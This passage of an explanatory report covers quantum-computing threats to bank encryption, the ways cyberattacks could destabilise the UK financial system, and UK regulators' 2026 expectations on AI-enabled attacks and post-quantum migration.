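| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Same |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
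| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About 1 hour | Cat qubits |

The machines with the smallest numbers in the table aren't necessarily the easiest to build. The RSA-2048 design with cat qubits assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, and Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that even two months would be far beyond anything measured so far. If the qubits go only an hour without one, the estimate doubles to about 45,000. An earlier Pinnacle design uses fewer than 100,000 qubits but connects each to ten others. Babbush and colleagues think half a million qubits on a simple grid would probably be easier to build.

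The number of operations needed is falling too. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a search guided by large language models to redesign Gidney's circuit, and cut the number of its most resource-intensive operations by up to 78.6%. Their fastest designs use more than 2,400 logical qubits, compared with about 1,400 in Gidney's, so the improvement is mainly in running time.

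### The hardware of 2026

Existing quantum computers are far from being able to break RSA-2048 encryption. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) tested leading processors from Google, IBM and Quantinuum to find the largest test calculation, counted in operations, that each could complete with acceptable accuracy. Quantinuum's Helios (98 qubits) managed about 1,500 operations, Google's Willow (105 qubits) 216 and IBM's machine (156 qubits) 204. Breaking RSA-2048 would require about 250 million operations on the same scale, more than 160,000 times what Helios managed.

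The sceptics can also point to the rate of progress. The scores have doubled about every 1.4 years for Quantinuum and every 2.1 years for IBM. If that pace continued, according to Proctor and colleagues, the machines would be large enough only between 2050 and 2070. Even this may be optimistic for machines without error correction, because errors limit the length of the calculations they can run.

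Breaking encryption therefore depends on error correction, and the evidence on that from 2026 is mixed. When Proctor and colleagues ran a simple error-corrected version of their test on Helios, the machine completed only 40 operations, far fewer than it did without correction. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) used a better code on Helios, and corrected operations outperformed uncorrected ones in every comparison they made. The results are compatible because Berthusen and colleagues tested separate components and left out the most demanding type of operation, which Shor's algorithm needs in huge numbers.

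In their experiment, a stored logical qubit failed about once in 22,000 rounds of error correction. Gidney's design allows one failure in 10¹⁵ rounds, a rate about 46 billion times lower. In November, Hughes (2026) reported a lower failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios in *A new record in quantum error correction*. Even if that is a rate per round, it is five billion times the rate Gidney's design allows.

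The task is less hopeless than these ratios make it look. Once physical qubits are good enough, each increase in the size of the code divides the error rate again. Berthusen and colleagues cut their error rate by a factor of 4.5 by moving from a 10-qubit code to a 20-qubit one. Gidney calculated that about 1,350 physical qubits per logical qubit would be enough to reduce failures to one in 10¹⁵ rounds, if a million qubits worked as well as today's best hundred.

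That condition may be hard to meet. Gidney's estimate assumes a chip with no defective qubits, an objection the consultant Ivezic raises in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (2026). Researchers have held 6,100 atoms in place with lasers, but they did not compute with them. Cain and colleagues put the largest error-corrected experiments with atoms at about 500 qubits. Some impressive demonstrations also get around the problem by discarding runs with detected errors. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), researchers ran a hard calculation on 76 qubits this way, but a calculation with billions of operations would have almost no runs left.

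### When experts expect a capable machine

The best-known forecast comes from a yearly survey for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely somebody was to build a quantum computer that could break today's public-key cryptography. Their average estimate was 28 to 49% within 10 years and 51 to 70% within 15. The 10-year figure was the highest in the survey's seven editions, according to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, and half of the experts put the 10-year chance at roughly 50% or more.

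These numbers should be read with caution. People who work on quantum computers may be too hopeful about them, and Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks, as the company declared in Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024). On the other hand, the latest edition is dated 9 March 2026, so the experts answered before most of the lower estimates of 2026 came out.

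Companies also have reasons unrelated to codebreaking, such as simulating molecules, to build large quantum computers. The Bank of England has cited an estimate that quantum computing could raise UK productivity by up to 7% by 2045.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, the survey's co-author, is also known for a simple way to decide whether an organisation is already late. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the vulnerable encryption, and *z* the number of years until a capable machine exists. There is a problem if

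*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a bank must keep customer records secret for 10 years, its migration to new encryption will take 9 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 10 years away. Just before the migration ends, the bank may still send a record with the old encryption. That record must stay secret until year 19 (9 + 10), but an attacker who copied it could read it from year 10.

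If the bank finishes in 5 years, the sum is 15 and the gap shrinks to 5 years. If it sends the same amount of data every year and switches everything over at the end, both the number of exposed records and the average length of their exposure fall. Total exposure, the product of the two, falls by about 70%.

In this example, even an instant migration would only just be enough, since 10 + 0 = 10. If the records had to stay secret for 15 years, attackers could already be collecting data that they will be able to read while it still needs to be secret, however fast the bank migrated.

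The calculation is different for signatures. A payment that the bank checked and settled in 2027 doesn't become fraudulent because somebody can forge signatures in 2036. The danger is that the bank's systems will still accept the old signatures when the machine arrives, so for most signatures the test is whether *y* is greater than *z*. If the machine arrives in 10 years, the bank has one year to spare with a 9-year migration and five years with a 5-year migration.

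There are two important exceptions. Some devices have a built-in verification key that nobody can replace, so they stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. If a bank installs such a device today and keeps it for 12 years, the device will accept forged updates for the last two. The second exception is signed documents that serve as evidence for decades, such as long loan agreements, because a forger could later produce a fake with an old date. The bank would need some other proof of when the real document was signed.

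### Starting before anyone knows the date

Banks may have reason to act before the date is clearer, despite the state of the hardware. Gidney, whose estimate contributed much to the concern, doesn't expect a sufficiently large machine by 2030 but still supports phasing out vulnerable systems after that year, explaining, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

The survey suggests how much risk a bank would add by waiting. If it starts a 9-year migration next year, it will finish in year 10, and the experts on average put the chance that a capable machine will exist by then at 28 to 49%. If it starts five years later, it will finish in year 15, when the chance is 51 to 70%. Even if the experts are far too optimistic about the technology and the true figures are a quarter of these, waiting would add considerable risk.

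Migrating too late could do a bank much more harm than migrating too early, which only means spending money sooner than necessary. A bank that migrates too late may have exposed records that cannot be made secret again, and it may have to replace its signatures in a hurry while attackers are already forging them. The US Government Accountability Office has warned that a failure to prepare could be "catastrophic" for the economy, as Combs (2026) reported in October in *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'*.

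Banks may not get a clear warning either. A government that builds a quantum computer capable of breaking encryption has good reasons to keep it secret, and researchers such as Babbush and colleagues now think it is wise to stop publishing the details of better attacks.

This argument is strongest for long-lived records and devices that are hard to update. It is weak for data that loses its value within weeks, and it doesn't justify replacing everything at once. But a bank can't tell which of its systems are urgent until it knows where it uses RSA and elliptic curves, so it makes sense to start looking now, even for someone who thinks a quantum computer that can break them is 25 years away.

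## When does a cyberattack threaten the whole financial system?

A cyberattack threatens the whole financial system when it interrupts services that the economy depends on and people can't get them elsewhere in time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024), which sets out how the Financial Policy Committee judges such risks, calls these "vital services". They include payments, lending and insurance.

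### The Bank's test

An incident can interrupt a vital service directly, for example by stopping card payments or disabling a bank or market that is hard to replace. The failure of a few small firms would rarely matter to the whole economy, but the economy could suffer if many failed together, or if customers thought they might. The FPC considers how long the disruption lasts, how far it spreads and whether there are alternatives, and sets no threshold in pounds or numbers of customers.

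In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which immediately malfunctioned. The failure affected all of TSB's branches and a significant proportion of its 5.2 million customers, and the bank later paid a fine of £48.65 million. Other banks kept working, so the damage was mostly limited to TSB. In June of the same year, 5.2 million Visa transactions in the UK and elsewhere failed. That came closer to a system-wide problem, because customers of many banks rely on Visa. The Bank of England used its legal powers to make Visa Europe carry out the recommendations of an independent review.

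The FPC calls individual firms' precautions the "essential foundation" of the system's resilience, but they aren't always enough. Suppose five banks each have a 1% chance per year of losing their payment systems for a day because a supplier fails. If they use five unconnected suppliers, the chance that all five have such a failure in the same year is one in ten billion. If they share one supplier, it is one in a hundred. Each bank's risk manager would report the same 1% in both cases, and might not know which suppliers the other banks use.

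Backup plans can have the same weakness. Several banks may plan to use the same recovery service, which can't help all of them at once. A bank may also protect itself in ways that harm others, such as holding on to its cash. Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* that the potential for wider harm comes from the structure of the financial system and the behaviour of those in it, neither of which a single bank can do much about.

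### Payments that don't arrive

When a firm can't pay or settle trades, the firms that deal with it can't work properly either. In January 2023, criminals attacked ION, a company that helps clear derivatives trades, with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. A year later, a ransomware attack on EquiLend, a platform for trading and lending securities, made it harder for its clients to manage their risks and send required reports to regulators, however well their own computers were working.

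Missing payments also cause shortages of cash. Banks use money received during the day to fund outgoing payments, so a bank that can receive but not send gradually drains cash from the others. This happened in the United States when an attack on a technology supplier stopped several banks from sending payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's large-value payment system. Kotidis and Schreft (2022) studied the episode using confidential data. According to the Bank of England's summary of their findings, other banks received less money than usual and had to use their reserves, or borrow from the Federal Reserve or in the market, to stop the shortage from spreading.

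In financial markets, a similar problem can arise with collateral, the cash or securities that a trader hands over as a guarantee. When prices move against a trader, the clearing house demands more collateral, which is known as a margin call. A firm that has the money could still miss the call because its computers are down, and the clearing house might then begin default proceedings. In May 2026, Liz Oakes, an external member of the FPC, mentioned missed margin calls as one way an outage could cause a shortage of cash. The sums are large, with the UK's securities depository settling over £1 trillion of transactions a day, according to the Bank of England.

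Operational problems can also worsen a crisis that began for other reasons. In September 2022, funds that help pension schemes cover their long-term promises suddenly needed more collateral. Slow procedures at the funds and pension schemes delayed the collateral, and some banks holding the funds' assets couldn't keep up with requests. The delays added to the pressure to sell assets in a market already under stress. A cyberattack didn't cause these delays, but one that week could have done much more harm than in a calm week.

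### Withdrawals

The FPC thinks an operational incident is most likely to cause financial instability through a loss of confidence. Staff can process some payments by hand, and a bank short of cash may be able to borrow, but there is no such workaround for lost confidence.

Suppose an attack takes down one bank's app, and a second bank uses the same software. Customers of the second bank don't know whether their app will be next. Moving some money to another bank is easy, and they could be unable to pay for food if they wait. If enough of them move their money, the second bank has a run even though its computers work. Other banks may become reluctant to lend to it for the same reason.

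Deposit insurance helps less here than in an ordinary run. It compensates customers when a bank fails, but doesn't get them cash while a solvent bank's systems are down. Clear information probably helps more, but it may be scarce, because victims may not know how far the attackers got or how long repairs will take.

### Data that nobody can trust

If attackers change account balances or payment instructions, a bank's systems may keep running and send the wrong payments. Firms that deal with the bank can't tell which payments are correct, so the safest response may be to disconnect from it, which stops the correct payments too.

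Recovering from an attack that alters data may take much longer than recovering from an ordinary outage. If the alterations began a week before anyone noticed, the latest backups contain them too. Staff must find the last reliable copy, reconstruct everything that has happened since, and compare the result with other firms' records. They must then convince those firms that reconnecting is safe. In the meantime, doubts about the data can make firms unwilling to trade and prices hard to set.

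### Shared suppliers and shared flaws

In November the Bank of England wrote that "common and critical dependencies can intensify disruption". A dependency is common if many firms have it, and critical if firms can't provide important services without it. The Bank added that developments in frontier AI were deepening firms' connections through shared technologies and suppliers.

Cloud computing is the most familiar example. When Google Cloud had an outage in October 2026, customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut were among those who reported problems (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). The financial industry rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider that same month, Business Quarter reported. The existence of other providers doesn't help much during an outage, because banks may struggle to move their services quickly and safely.

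Firms that run the same program share its flaws, even if each runs it on its own computers rather than in a shared data centre. An attacker who finds one flaw may be able to use it against all of them. The Bank's example is the SolarWinds hack of 2020, which exploited a weakness in widely used software.

In July the Bank of England described three scenarios for the effect of AI on these risks. In the best one, defenders stay ahead of attackers, and the main problems are constant patching and the outages that some fixes cause. In the worst, attackers quickly get much better models, unfixed flaws pile up, and similar weaknesses let attackers into several firms at once. Shared suppliers matter most in the intermediate scenario, where large banks defend themselves well but a smaller supplier or a telecoms company doesn't, and the effects spread to many firms. They matter in the best scenario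 too, because banks could come to rely on a handful of AI companies for their defence. An outage at one of those companies would slow repairs at many banks, and a flaw that its model tends to miss might stay open at all of them.

A big cloud company may still have better security than most of its customers, and the FPC accepts that outside suppliers can make some firms more resilient. If the shared supplier in the earlier example cut the yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.2%, each bank would fail one-fifth as often. But all five would still fail together once in 500 years on average, far more often than with separate suppliers. This gives the authorities a reason to supervise the most important suppliers directly, which is the purpose of the UK's critical third parties regime.

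### When firms disconnect to be safe

A shutdown can cause as much disruption as the attack it is meant to stop. If a shared supplier finds signs of an intruder, it may switch off its service while it investigates. Firms that use the service may also disconnect before they know whether the intruder could reach them. Each decision can be sensible, since a firm that stays connected risks letting the attacker in. But if twenty banks disconnect from a supplier that turns out not to have been breached, their customers still lose the service.

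Frontier AI could make such decisions more common. When attackers can exploit a flaw before the supplier fixes it, the supplier has to choose between leaving the service exposed and turning it off.

A failure of shared encryption would affect an unusually wide range of firms at once. Competing banks and their suppliers use the same few public-key methods, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. A bank whose cloud provider fails may have a second one, but if RSA is broken, the second provider probably has the same problem. In July the Bank of England wrote that a firm was only as safe from quantum attacks as the outside suppliers behind its important services.

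This shock could spread even if attackers broke into very few places. An early quantum computer would probably be too slow to attack every bank at once. But once banks knew it existed, they would struggle to decide which signed instructions to trust. Some might stop accepting them, and the disruption would then reach banks whose keys nobody had broken.

CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment system, has had a very small failure of this general type. On 31 July 2024, an expired certificate in the Bank of England's own systems disrupted CHAPS settlement for 91 minutes, according to the Bank's *Payment and settlement statistics*. Computers typically use certificates to check which public key belongs to another computer. Nobody had broken any encryption, and replacing one certificate is a small job compared with replacing the method behind all of them.

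### The deadline for payments

The FPC's impact tolerance for critical payments expects the financial system to be able to complete them by the end of the day they are due (the "value date"), even after a severe but plausible disruption. A four-hour outage can therefore be tolerable if it starts at 9am but not if it starts at 4pm. Large banks, insurers and financial market infrastructures have to consider this deadline when they set tolerances for their own payment services. As of March 2024, the FPC had not set tolerances for other vital services, though it was considering some.

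In 2022 the Bank ran a stress test in which an imaginary incident damaged the data behind retail payments. The FPC kept the deadline afterwards, but acknowledged that trying to meet it could sometimes do more harm than missing it, for example when data were corrupt. A million wrong payments could take weeks to undo, which would be worse than the nuisance of late ones.

### An example: one supplier and four banks

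CHAPS shows how much money the deadline involves. It settles each payment individually between accounts at the Bank of England, and handles 91% of UK payments by value but only 0.4% by number. CHAPS settled £93.9 trillion in 2025, according to Pay.UK's *Quarterly Statistical Report 2025 Q4* (2026), which is about £370 billion per working day. The daily average for November 2025 was £389 billion.

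Suppose that four banks use the same supplier to send their payment instructions, and that together they send 30% of CHAPS payments by value, or £111 billion a day. For simplicity, assume they send these payments evenly from 6am to 6pm. At noon, an attack disables the supplier. The four banks can still receive money but can't send any. They still have £55.5 billion to send that day, and £9.25 billion of it goes unpaid every hour the supplier is down.

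| Supplier recovers at | Payments held up by then | Speed needed to finish by 6pm | Speed needed if CHAPS stays open until 7.30pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2pm | £18.5 billion | 1.5 times normal | 1.1 times normal |
| 4pm | £37 billion | 3 times normal | 1.7 times normal |
| 5pm | £46 billion | 6 times normal | 2.4 times normal |
| Next morning | £55.5 billion | Deadline missed | Deadline missed |

The £55.5 billion is delayed rather than lost, but the delay may still prevent a family from completing a house purchase or cause a company to miss a debt payment that it has the money to make.

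The table also leaves out what happens to other banks in the meantime. Take a fifth bank that doesn't use the supplier. It normally sends £1 billion an hour to the four banks and gets £1 billion an hour back. After noon, it keeps paying but receives nothing. If it has £3 billion to spare, it runs out at 3pm and has to borrow or hold back its own payments. If it holds them back, the banks that were expecting its money run short as well. So banks that don't use the supplier may run short of money even if it recovers at 4pm and everyone meets the deadline.

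The amounts also depend on the day. CHAPS's daily record is £642.7 billion, settled on 3 October 2022, shortly after the trouble in the pension funds. The same failure at noon that day would have left the four banks with about £96 billion to pay. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage might wait for such a day.

### No crisis so far

No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic financial crisis. In March 2024 the Bank wrote that no operational incident of any kind in the UK financial sector had led to financial instability. Attacks and outages had been common for years by then.

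Several incidents also show how well the system can cope. In November 2023 a ransomware attack hit ICBC Financial Services, an American broker that clears trades in US government bonds. It caused some disruption, but traders had other ways to deal, and the market as a whole kept working. On 18 July 2024 a fault at Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, stopped CHAPS settlement for 245 minutes. The Bank extended the day by about 90 minutes and settled every payment that banks had submitted. In August 2023 a technical problem delayed the opening of the Bank's settlement system by more than six hours, but the system still settled all the payments submitted that day.

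But these incidents were relatively easy to handle in important respects. The two CHAPS outages were caused by faults, so there was no intruder who might have altered the data or come back. ICBC was one of many brokers in its market. The Fedwire episode is more worrying, because the other banks had to act to stop the shortage from spreading and needed a source of cash to do so. It supports the FPC's account of how trouble spreads, but also shows that banks and a central bank can contain it.

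A clean record over 20 years also couldn't rule out a systemic cyber crisis every few decades, though it would be good evidence that such crises aren't likely in any given year. If the chance of a crisis were 5% a year, there would still be a 36% chance of getting through 20 years without one. At 20% a year, that chance would be only about 1%. AI weakens the evidence further, since most of that record comes from a time when attackers had much less capable tools.

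The size of the possible damage is even less certain. Neither the FPC's 2024 account nor the three scenarios in the July report include an estimate of the cost of a systemic incident. The case for preparing therefore depends more on the mechanisms, which are well understood and partly observed, than on any forecast.

### Trading agents are a different risk

The FPC also warned in November that AI agents could cause a market sell-off without any cyberattack. If many agents react to the same news in similar ways, they may all sell at once, push prices down and trigger more selling. Business Quarter reported the committee's view that this could happen even when each agent does what its owner intended. Regulators would need to see how the agents behave together and have some way to intervene, because better protection against hackers wouldn't prevent this kind of sell-off.

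The committee thought that systemically important parts of finance still made only limited use of agents. In the October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had some with conditional autonomy. But the Bank said in July that trading firms used the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk jobs. To study what might happen if that changes, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, in which agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market.

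The two risks could still combine in a bank run. The FPC expects widespread use of agents could speed up deposit movements. After news of a cyberattack, agents managing people's savings might move the money before the bank knew whether the attackers had reached it.

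## What are firms asked to do about AI-enabled attacks?

The UK authorities want financial firms to do mostly familiar things, such as fixing flaws and rehearsing recovery, but faster and across more systems. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury set this out in a joint statement on 15 May 2026, which covers five areas. They said they did not intend it to introduce new expectations.

Firms may still have more to do, because the existing rules set outcomes that firms must meet. A firm has to keep its important services within their impact tolerances in a "severe but plausible" disruption. In July the Bank of England wrote that frontier AI might change which scenarios meet that description by making faster and more widespread disruption more credible. A bank's recovery plan could therefore become inadequate without any change to the plan or the rule.

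### The five areas of the joint statement

The statement has no deadlines or pass marks, so supervisors have to judge whether each bank has done enough.

The authorities want boards and senior managers to understand frontier AI well enough to set the bank's direction and oversee the people managing the risk. Spending should reflect the greater danger to systems whose makers no longer support them, so a bank might have to replace an old system years earlier than planned. Minutes showing that directors changed a date or a budget after discussing the risk would be stronger evidence of change than attendance at a training session. The authorities also suggest that firms check their insurance, though a payout wouldn't restore a payment service.

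The second area is vulnerability management, the work of finding, ranking and fixing flaws. Firms should do it "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate, while limiting the risk that the fixes cause problems. A bank whose change committee meets once a week would probably need a quicker route for urgent fixes. To check progress, a supervisor could ask how long the bank takes to install fixes for serious flaws, but the average can mislead. If a bank fixes 95 servers in two days and another five in 60 days, the average is under five days, but an attacker has almost two months to get into one of those five. The supervisor would also need to know how many outages the changes caused.

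A bank also has to manage flaws in other companies' software. The authorities expect it to know which outside applications, services and code libraries, including open-source ones, are part of its network, and to cope when suppliers report many flaws at once. Many banks would have to make an inventory of the components inside products they have bought. A supervisor could test the inventory by naming a common library and timing how long the bank takes to list every system that contains it. Over 40% of the cyber incidents reported in 2025 involved a third party, according to FCA data cited by Araullo in *UK regulators tighten cyber rules as third-party breaches surge*.

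Protection means reducing the "attack surface", which is everything an attacker could reach and try to exploit. A bank can close connections it doesn't need and limit what each employee and program can access. The most convincing evidence that these measures work would come from a test in which hired hackers start with a branch employee's password and see how far they get. The statement also suggests AI-enabled defences, which are another form of protection.

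For response and recovery, the authorities refer firms to practices that the regulators published in October 2025. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reported that the most mature firms had started defining impact tolerances by the value and volume of affected business as well as by duration. This makes sense because a two-hour outage on payday holds up many more payments than one on a Sunday. But the practices came mainly from large firms and, as A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish effective practices on cyber response and recovery capabilities* (2025) explains, from the firms' self-assessments. A supervisor would learn more from a timed exercise in which a bank restores a service from backups.

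### What July and November added

In July the FPC advised firms to plan for faster patching as a lasting condition rather than a temporary surge. It also asked whether the current standard of recovery was still high enough. For the systems that matter most to financial stability, it raised two stronger options, without requiring either. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which staff reinstall everything on empty machines in an environment cut off from the infected network. The other is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service while the main systems are down.

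On 19 November, a week before the November *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA proposed more detailed guidance on governance, incident response, recovery and supply-chain risk, and invited comments until 26 February 2027. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, reported that the guidance was most relevant to firms that both the PRA and the FCA regulate, such as banks, building societies and insurers. The regulators also advised payment institutions, electronic money institutions and UK investment exchanges to follow it.

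On the same day, the regulators published "effective practices" on AI, which are not part of the consultation. Financial News reported their view that attackers with advanced AI could exploit flaws within hours or days, where they once needed weeks or months. The regulators therefore want firms to move from periodic patching to "exposure management", which means continuously looking for any weakness an attacker could use. This includes mistakes no patch can fix, such as a folder of customer files left open to the internet. They want firms to start with outward-facing systems and work inwards. They also expect boards to seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not just in theory.

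| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operational resilience rules | In force since 2022, fully since March 2025 | Binding |
| Rules on reporting incidents and suppliers | Published March 2026 | Binding from 18 March 2027 |
| Joint statement on frontier AI | 15 May 2026 | Restates existing expectations |
| Draft guidance on cyber risk | 19 November 2026 | Explains existing rules; open for comment |
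| Effective practices on AI | 19 November 2026 | Non-binding; not open for formal comment |

The regulators supported their case with a rise in incident reports. Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, according to *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* (Seers, 2026). The only higher monthly total in the past five years was 49 in June 2023, when criminals exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit. The October figure is a reason for concern about cyberattacks, but it is weak evidence about AI's role. It doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and one flaw in a popular program can produce many reports in a month.

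### Fast fixes and careful testing

The right balance between fast patching and the risk of outages differs from system to system. Suppose a break-in would cost a bank £40 million and a failed fix would cost £5 million. One day of testing lowers the chance that the fix fails from 4% to 1%, which saves £150,000 on average. The bank should test for that day only if the delay raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.375 percentage points, because a larger rise would cost more than £150,000 on average.

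| Illustrative system | Chance of a break-in during the extra day | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the internet, before AI | 0.1% | £40,000 | Test first |
| Faces the internet, attackers use AI | 0.5% | £200,000 | Install now |
| Deep inside the network, attackers use AI | 0.05% | £20,000 | Test first |

With these numbers, AI reverses the right decision for the exposed system but not for the internal one, which supports the regulators' advice to start with outward-facing systems. This calculation is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the daily chance of a break-in nearly this precisely.

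The regulators encourage automatic patching where feasible, and especially "hot patching", which updates a system without interrupting its service, so a bank doesn't have to wait for a quiet weekend. A hot patch can still contain a mistake, so a careful bank would install it on a few machines first and keep a quick way to reverse it.

### Automated defence and automated mistakes

An AI system that can block an attacker in seconds can block a customer by mistake just as quickly. Suppose a bank has two million logins a day, 20 of them by attackers, and its system blocks 19 of those 20 and 0.1% of the rest. It would block about 2,000 customer logins a day, more than 100 for every attacker it blocked.

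If staff spent five minutes checking each case before the system acted, the work would take about 170 hours a day, and some attackers would have finished before anyone looked. A more sensible approach would let the system take mild, reversible steps by itself, such as asking for a second proof of identity, and have a person decide on drastic ones, such as disconnecting the bank from a payment system. The regulators want human oversight to be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes", which is unlikely if an employee approves 400 alerts an hour and has nine seconds for each.

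Similar problems arise when a bank uses AI to search for flaws. The regulators warn that advanced models can give different answers when they repeat the same assessment, so firms need to validate the results. A scan that finds no flaws doesn't prove that a system is safe. If a model also writes the fixes and another program installs them everywhere without a check, one bad fix could take down the bank's service.

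### Systems that a bank can't patch quickly

Some old systems can't be patched because the manufacturer no longer produces fixes. Others are so important and so poorly understood that a bank risks changing them only a few times a year. The July report lists dependence on old technology among the things that can delay a repair even when the bank knows about the flaw.

The bank can isolate such a system until it can be replaced. It might cut the system off from the internet, accept connections from only a few machines and have a newer program check every request before it reaches the system. This works well for an archive that hardly anyone uses, but less well for the main ledger, which has to take instructions from the app, the branches and the payment systems. An attacker who controls one of those may still get through.

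Replacing a system has its own dangers, as TSB's troubled move to a new platform in 2018 showed. But a bank that can't patch a system should still be able to show its supervisor who is responsible for it, when it will be replaced, and that somebody has tried and failed to get past its isolation.

### Who has the strongest models?

Not all banks have access to the best AI for defence. Developers reserve some models for trusted users and release others with guardrails. The Bank of England's July report gave technology companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks as examples of trusted users, and did not name any UK banks among them.

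Guardrails can hinder defenders, because a bank that asks a model to attack its own website sends much the same request as a criminal would. A developer can solve this by checking who its customers are, but it must then decide which banks to trust, and a large bank with a security team probably qualifies more easily than a small lender.

Banks' own access to advanced AI models matters less than it may seem, because banks also benefit when their software suppliers use strong models, and a model is of limited use to a bank that can't fix the flaws it finds. The regulators wrote in November that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence". The FCA had heard something similar from firms. Regulation Tomorrow reported that the FCA noted in September that models had improved firms' discovery and analysis of flaws but worked best with support around them.

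### What smaller firms can do

Smaller firms often have simpler systems because they buy most of their software, but they have fewer experts and less money. The FPC thinks many will find faster patching particularly difficult. A building society that rents its banking platform can't patch the platform itself, but it can take other steps that don't require a frontier model. It can ask how fast the supplier installs urgent fixes, put a time limit in the next contract, and find out whether the supplier could help all its clients at once after an attack. It can also keep its own laptops up to date, remove unused accounts, and store a backup where an intruder on its network can't reach it.

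The authorities offer some free help. The NCSC has a Cyber Action Toolkit for sole traders and small organisations, including financial ones. The FCA publishes lessons from a group of up to 140 firms that discuss cyber security with it. The FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026) covers incident response and recovery at scale, including what members found difficult. The FPC has also welcomed a blueprint from GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, for a national defence system that would use advanced AI. The system isn't protecting anyone yet, but shared protection of this kind could help small firms most, because they wouldn't have to build their own.

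### Cost, overlap and the case for new duties

Firms have until February to comment formally on the draft guidance, so much of the early reaction comes from the lawyers who advise them. Hopkins (2026), in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, said the May statement was less about new requirements than about "recalibrating" what firms already do. Baker McKenzie (2026) warned firms not to dismiss it for that reason, because they should expect regulators to judge their controls against a more demanding threat. Ropes & Gray (2026) also saw general principles turning into practical supervisory expectations. Law firms sell compliance advice and have some interest in making such statements sound important, but their reading fits how the operational resilience rules work.

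If supervisors judge firms by the AI practices, the practices will have some of the effect of rules, which could be unfair because firms had no formal chance to comment on them. The regulators could reduce this concern by accepting other methods that work equally well.

Cost is a more common worry, especially for small firms. The FPC has acknowledged that the cost of cyber resilience can be a significant barrier to their growth. Overlapping rules add to the cost. The consultation closes 20 days before the new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers take effect. According to the law firm Linklaters, firms have to fit those rules into their existing processes, including the ones they built for DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. A bank that operates in both the UK and the EU may have to report the same attack under two sets of rules while it is still trying to stop it.

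Others may doubt that guidance is enough. In October the FCA warned that firms' existing controls couldn't keep up with the risks from AI (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). A clearer explanation of the rules won't fix a shortage of engineers or an outdated ledger. Enforcement might do more. According to BCLP's *Cyber Resilience in Financial Services* (2026), UK regulators had not yet used the full range of their powers against poor cyber security, but were unlikely to keep holding back.

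The authorities say firms asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like. "Our response shouldn't always be more rules," said Nikhil Rathi, the head of the FCA. Katharine Braddick, who runs the PRA, said regulators need confidence that firms have strong controls and can "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents".

The authorities' approach to patching seems right. A rule that banks must install every serious fix within 48 hours would be easy to enforce, but it would push them to skip tests on internal systems where a few days' delay is safer. There is a stronger case for a new duty on recovery. Regulators could require the most important banks to be able to rebuild a critical system from empty machines within a set time. Banks would be free to choose how, and supervisors could check compliance by timing a rebuild.

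## How, and by when, should firms replace vulnerable encryption?

The NCSC wants UK organisations to finish replacing vulnerable encryption by the end of 2035, and the FPC wants the most important financial firms to move faster. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on the same day as the November report, calls an orderly transition "a priority" with "implications for actions and decisions firms have to take now". It also says the committee wants firms to accelerate their long-term preparations.

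### The national timetable

The NCSC expects an organisation to set its goals, find where it uses vulnerable encryption and make a plan by the end of 2028. It should then move its high-priority systems to quantum-resistant encryption by the end of 2031 and the rest by the end of 2035. A bank that starts in January 2027 would have two years to search and plan, three more to move its high-priority systems and four more to move the rest.

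In December, Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) reported that the FPC wanted systemically important institutions to move faster than the NCSC's timeline. The record of the FPC's 19 November meeting confirms that the committee judged firms "with the greatest systemic impact" should be ahead of the NCSC's dates, but the committee didn't name the firms or give earlier dates. The meeting came before the AI discoveries about encryption that led the Bank to press lenders again in December.

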